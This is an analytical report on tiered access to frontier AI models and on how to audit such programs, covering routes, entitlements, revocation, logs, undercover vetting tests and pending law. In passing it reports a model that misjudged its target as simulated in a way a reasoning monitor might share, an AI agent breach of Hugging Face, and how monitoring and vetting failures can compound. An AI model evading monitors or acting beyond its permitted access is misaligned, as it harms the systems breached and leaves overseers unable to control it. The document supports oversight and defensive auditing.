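1. Tiered access slows casual misuse. Somebody without much skill or patience gets a refusal or a weaker model, and may give up. The techniques that often worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards in Anthropic's tests. The claim is only about slowing, because the same person could try an open model instead.
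2. It helps to attribute use. Vetting ties an account to a real person or organization, and logs tie requests to the account. Even without vetting, Anthropic traced some of the fraudulent accounts to particular researchers. Attribution is less reliable when colleagues share a key or an intruder forges a token.
3. It lets the developer cut off access. A developer can do this in minutes, and in June Anthropic switched off Fable for all its customers. The claim ranks below attribution because the developer first has to find out which account to close, which is where most of the time went in the nine cases.
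4. It delays capable attackers. The lag of open models suggests a delay of some months in cybersecurity. This evidence is indirect, since it shows when attackers could have had an equal model for the taking and not how many got into the restricted one earlier. The Discord group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement, and it was not trying to attack anybody.
5. It excludes a determined state. None of the cases supports this. Storm-0558, which US investigators link to the Chinese government, got past the login system of one of the world's largest technology companies. No state is publicly known to have entered a trusted access program, though one could have done so unnoticed. A state may also have strong models of its own.

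The distinction matters for OpenAI's trust-based claim because that claim concerns catastrophic harm. States and other well-organized groups seem the most likely to attempt harm on that scale, and they are also the groups that tiered access is least able to keep out.

### When imperfect layers add up

Supporters of tiered access can accept most of this. Their best reply is that a gate and monitoring of the people who get through it can work well together even if each misses a good deal. A gate reduces the number of users to watch, attaches names to them and gives the developer an idea of what their normal work looks like. Strange behavior is much easier to notice among 75 penetration testers than among hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

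Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 attackers apply to a program. Vetting stops 90 of them, and monitoring catches 80% of the rest before they do any damage, so two succeed. Vetting alone would have let through 10, and monitoring alone would have let through 20.

The estimate of two successful attackers assumes that the layers fail for different reasons, which may not be true in this example. The ten attackers who got past the reviewers were the best at looking like penetration testers, and they will probably also be good at making their requests look like a penetration tester's. In that case, vetting has already removed the attackers whom monitoring would have caught most easily. If monitoring catches only 20% of the remaining ten, eight succeed instead of two.

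Other layers more obviously share a cause of failure, as when several controls rely on the same identity provider or a front company receives the alerts about itself.

AISI's case illustrates how one mistaken belief could defeat both a model's training and the system meant to catch failures of that training. Some monitoring relies on reading a model's reasoning for signs that it is about to misbehave. If the model wrongly concludes that its target is simulated, a monitor that reads this reasoning may make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 for this reason.

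The two safeguards that worked in July were ordinary network monitoring, which reacted to where data was going, and a software maintainer who found some code suspicious. Neither relied on the model's reasoning or on AISI's status as a trusted tester. Both could have failed. The network alert came three days after the behavior began, and AISI admits that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner. It also writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

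## How to audit a tiered-access program

An audit of a tiered-access program should check whether the people who can use a restricted capability are the ones the developer's rule admits, and whether the developer could catch and correct a mistake in time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an independent audit of this kind. The tests below are in the order an auditor would run them, because most build on earlier results.

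### The rule and the routes

The auditor first obtains the written access rule, with its date, its exceptions and the names of those who may change it. The rule is a useful standard only if it is clear enough to decide real cases. To check this, two people who took no part in the decisions can each apply it to, say, 20 past applications. If they often disagree with each other or with the developer, too much depends on the individual reviewer. If officials chose the users by unpublished criteria, the auditor can check only the resulting list of names. Even a clear rule may be a bad one, since a developer whose rule admitted every registered company could follow it perfectly and pass most of the later tests.

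The auditor next lists every route to the restricted capability by finding every running copy of the model and tracing which services and accounts can send requests to it. This works better than starting from a product catalog, which omits routes that nobody thinks of as products. For the hospital's cyber tier, the list might include the chat window, the coding tool, the API, cloud resellers, security products with the model built in, evaluation vendors, staff tools and test servers.

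An auditor can check the list of access routes against computing records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend tracking how a company uses its chips, mainly to reveal models it has not disclosed to the auditor. The same records could expose a route missing from the list, because any copy of the model needs chips to answer requests. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is technically hard, and that less thorough audits will have to take the company's word. No check can prove that the list is complete, and even Anthropic's search of its own cybersecurity tests missed some records.

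### Entitlements and refusals

After listing the routes, the auditor compares the recorded entitlements with the approvals. The entitlements should come straight from the live system, since a spreadsheet prepared for the audit may leave out discrepancies. Software can compare all of the developer's records, and every entitlement should match an approval that is still valid. For a random sample of customers, the auditor compares each customer's settings with its current staff list, which would expose a hospital analyst who left in spring but still belongs to the cyber group. The auditor should also list everyone who could grant the tier to themselves or others. A perfect match shows only that the records agree, so it would not reveal an impostor whom a reviewer had approved.

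The auditor then checks that accounts without permission can't get in. The test request should be harmless, such as a question about the weather, so that a classifier is unlikely to block it. An approved account should send the same request at the same time, because if both requests fail, the service may be down. Six routes, four models and five kinds of account (public, lower-tier, expired and so on) make 120 combinations, few enough for software to try them all after every change.

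Many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers share a model and differ only in their safeguards. A harmless question gets much the same answer in each of these tiers, so the auditor needs the system's own record of which safeguards it applied. If every test request is refused, the audit shows that the listed routes were closed to the test accounts on that day. It doesn't cover routes missing from the list or the use of a stolen credential.

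### Revocation and logs

To time revocation, the auditor asks the developer to withdraw access from a test account that is active on every access route. The auditor then records when the last request succeeds on each route, including requests from an agent that was already running. If access ends after two minutes in the chat window, 14 minutes through the API and 26 hours through a cloud reseller, the auditor should report 26 hours, because an average would hide the slowest route. The auditor should run a second test from the customer's side, in which a customer such as a hospital removes an analyst from its own login system. Neither test measures how long the developer would take to discover which account to revoke.

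To test the logs, the auditor keeps a diary of every test request. The auditor then gives the developer's investigators a date and a model and asks them to work out who used the model, by which route, under which entitlement and with which safeguards. Their answer should match the diary. The auditor should also ask about some dates several months back, because Daybreak's rules for Blue users changed within nine days in November and Microsoft could not tell from its logs what intruders had read. Anthropic normally deletes prompts and answers after 30 days, so for older dates the test can cover who used a model but generally not what they asked.

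A match is good evidence that the logs capture ordinary requests. It doesn't prove that the person named in the log sent them, since an intruder using an analyst's token would be logged as that analyst.

### Undercover applications

The last test covers vetting, and it needs written authorization from a senior executive at the developer. The reviewers should not know which applications are tests. Testers can set up real companies that do no business, as GAO did, but a private auditor shouldn't forge government documents. If a reviewer approves one of these companies, the testers send only harmless requests, and the developer closes the account afterward.

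The auditor needs the reviewer's file as well as the decision, because the file shows whether the reviewer checked the applicant's claims. Some of the test applicants should be genuine but hard to verify, such as small foreign laboratories that have agreed to take part. Otherwise a program that refused everybody would get a perfect score. A clean result suggests that the program can catch impostors about as convincing as the testers, but the test doesn't measure whether it would stop genuine professionals who intend harm.

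### What 300 clean tests prove

Some of these tests rely on samples, and a sample without failures is easy to overrate. Suppose each test has the same chance *p* of revealing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all pass is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

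The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is slightly too high for small samples, so the table gives exact values.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| **10** | 26% |
| **30** | 9.5% |
| **300** | 1.0% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% |

An auditor can probably submit only about ten undercover applications. Even if reviewers reject all ten, they might still be approving one in four similar impostors.

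The tests must also be random and independent. If an auditor sends 300 requests in one afternoon from the same account by the same route, they provide little more evidence than a single test. A random sample also cannot include a route that nobody listed.

Even a proper random sample is unlikely to reveal a rare fault that an attacker is looking for. Suppose 10,000 accounts should have no access to the cyber tier, but one does by mistake. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that account. The auditor will probably find nothing and correctly report that fewer than 1% of accounts have the fault. But an attacker doesn't pick accounts at random and needs only the one that works. To have a 95% chance of finding that account, the auditor would have to check 9,500 accounts, so it makes sense to check them all.

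Sampling is best for work that needs human judgment, such as rereading approval files, while software should check every entitlement. The auditor's remaining time is better spent on the areas where faults are most likely, such as old components, vendors and anything the developer changed recently.

### What the current proposals would add

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels cover a company's safety and security in general, but the last column applies them to access controls.

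| Level | Length and estimated cost | What an auditor could conclude about access |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | The routes tested refused unapproved accounts, but the list of routes is the developer's |
| **AAL-2** | Months, $1 million or more | In the areas sampled, entitlements matched approvals and staff followed the rule |
| **AAL-3** | Several years, several million dollars a year | Nearly all routes are under continuous checks, and important changes are unlikely to go unnoticed |
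| **AAL-4** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are loose. In January they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026, while the two higher levels still needed research. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 looks too weak for a restricted tier, because the auditor sees few internal records and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which most of the tests above would be possible.

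They also name "portfolio blindness," a mistake such audits could easily make, in which the auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical of the rest. An auditor who tested only Daybreak's public API might give it a good report without looking at a vendor's test environment.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers a different task, measuring what a model can do. Its access levels run from AL1, at which evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, to AL3, at which they can examine and retrain the model itself. Even full access to the model's internals doesn't show who holds an entitlement. But evaluators may be able to test a model with its classifiers off, even at AL1. An access auditor could use the results to judge how much harm a wrong entitlement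 could do, and so which tier deserves the strictest audit.

In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) published *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which measures how far an auditor can make up for limited access to a model with more queries or more computing. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. Queries and computing mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. It also mattered more than queries or computing for detecting lies told by language models.

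None of the tasks involved access controls, though the three researchers suggest extending their method to resources such as logs and documentation. For access controls, more queries could probably make up for a lack of other resources only to a limited extent. They let an auditor test more refusals, but they can't replace the entitlement records, because an auditor can't test an account without knowing it exists. The result on substituted answers also points to a risk that a developer could send the auditor's requests through a better-guarded system than its customers use. Some tests should therefore come from ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognize.

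Goyal and colleagues also describe how little authority outside investigators had after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Under such terms, an auditor might verify specific claims about access but could not look for routes the developer had missed.

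### What the law requires

No law in force appears to specifically require an audit of access tiers. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest, because it calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information about them and enough time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. The provision also covers only model evaluations, so a developer could comply without letting anyone inspect its entitlements.

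California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these so narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, would create two kinds of outside review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate.

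The bill lists what a framework must cover, including the security of model weights, but doesn't mention vetting or tiers. The annual audit would cover vetting and tiers only if later regulations added them to the list or the developer's own framework relied on them, as OpenAI's did in 2025. A licensed verifier, however, could go beyond the framework and find that a developer's vetting was too weak even if the developer had followed its own procedures.

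The bill's reporting duty has a similar gap. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, but the definition of an incident doesn't list unauthorized use of a restricted model through a service. The Discord group's use of Claude Mythos Preview would probably not have counted, since there is no sign that the group obtained the weights or caused serious harm.

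Six members of Congress, from both parties, sponsor the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to two House committees, with no action after that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act appears to have made no further progress by early December. Even if it passed immediately, developers would have at least a year before their first audit was due.

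Other pending bills focus on testing models. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes one from Senator Mark Warner that would create a framework for testing before deployment. Another would fine providers at least $100,000 a day for refusing the NSA access to a model, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Such tests could show that a capability is dangerous enough to restrict, but they wouldn't check whether the restriction works.

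### Ordinary security certifications

A developer may already have general security credentials to show its customers, most commonly a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed as of a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company has a working system for managing its security risks. It normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

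This work overlaps with an access audit. For a Type 2 report, the firm might select 25 former employees and confirm that the company closed their accounts on time. An access auditor could reuse those results as evidence about revocation.

But these audits test whether controls exist and operate, not whether they contain a dangerous capability. The company largely decides which systems the audits cover, so a vendor's environment or a test server may be left out. A developer could close every former employee's account on time and still let a public account reach the restricted model by a route nobody had listed. The auditor also has little reason to ask what someone could do with one incorrect permission. A 1% error rate might be tolerable for an expense system but far too high for a model that writes working exploits.

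### Who pays, and who watches the auditor

The developer will probably pay for the audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could not tie an annual auditor's fee to the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. These rules remove the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. For example, developers could pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire the auditors. Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies, since a $1 million audit is 0.01% of the $10 billion in spending at which the bill's strictest duties begin.

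An auditor's access can become a new route to the restricted capability, as a contractor's apparently did for Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a model that lacks safeguards to help with a cyberattack. They describe protections such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and records of what each evaluator opens.

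Access auditors need even less, because harmless requests and read-only records are enough for nearly all the tests above. Their notes may be the greater danger, since a list of every route and unrepaired fault would be very useful to an intruder. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict copying by annual auditors and require them to read sensitive material on site. The developer should include the auditors' own accounts in the list of entitlements and confirm that those accounts stop working when the audit ends.

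### How often to repeat the tests

Yearly audits are too infrequent for programs that change every month. An auditor who examined Daybreak in August would have reported on tiers that did not yet include GPT-6 or GPT-6.2. As an invented example, suppose a developer changes its models or tiers once a month, and each change has a 2% chance of opening the restricted tier to the wrong accounts. The chance of at least one fault in a year is 1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>, or about 22%. A fault would last about six months on average if the developer checked only once a year, but it might last an hour if software checked after every change.

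Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. For a tiered-access program, that could mean:

- after every change, automated tests of refusals and a full comparison of entitlements with approvals
- with every new model, tier, reseller or vendor, an update to the list of routes and a revocation test on whatever is new
- throughout the year, undercover applications at irregular intervals
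- once a year, a full review of the rule, the approval files, the logs and the customers' own settings

They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A report on a tier should therefore name the models, routes and rule version it covers, so that a customer can tell when it is out of date.

### Figures worth publishing

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report, but they could black out anything needed to protect cybersecurity or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Access controls are plainly such mechanisms, so the public might learn very little about them. Totals are much safer to release than details, because they don't show an intruder where to look. A developer could publish these every three months for each tier:

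| Figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| **Organizations and people with access, including vendors and the developer's own staff** | A shared login may count as one person |
| **Applications approved and refused, and refusals later reversed** | A low refusal rate may reflect good applicants or careless reviewers |
| **Undercover applications sent and approved** | Unconvincing impostors make vetting look better |
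| **Entitlements without a valid approval, and the age of the oldest** | A developer that rarely checks will find few |
| **Slowest revocation on any route** | It leaves out the time needed to notice a problem |
| **Unauthorized uses discovered, days until discovery, and who noticed** | Undiscovered cases are missing |

Every report of zero failures should state how many tests were run, since zero failures in 3,000 tests is much stronger evidence than zero in ten. An outside auditor should also be able to check the figures against the original records.

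These numbers could discourage developers from looking for faults, because those that search hardest will usually report the most. Customers and regulators should give more weight to who found each problem and how quickly than to the total. A developer that reports 12 unauthorized uses, all caught by its own staff within a day, probably has a better-run program than one that learned of its only reported case from a journalist.
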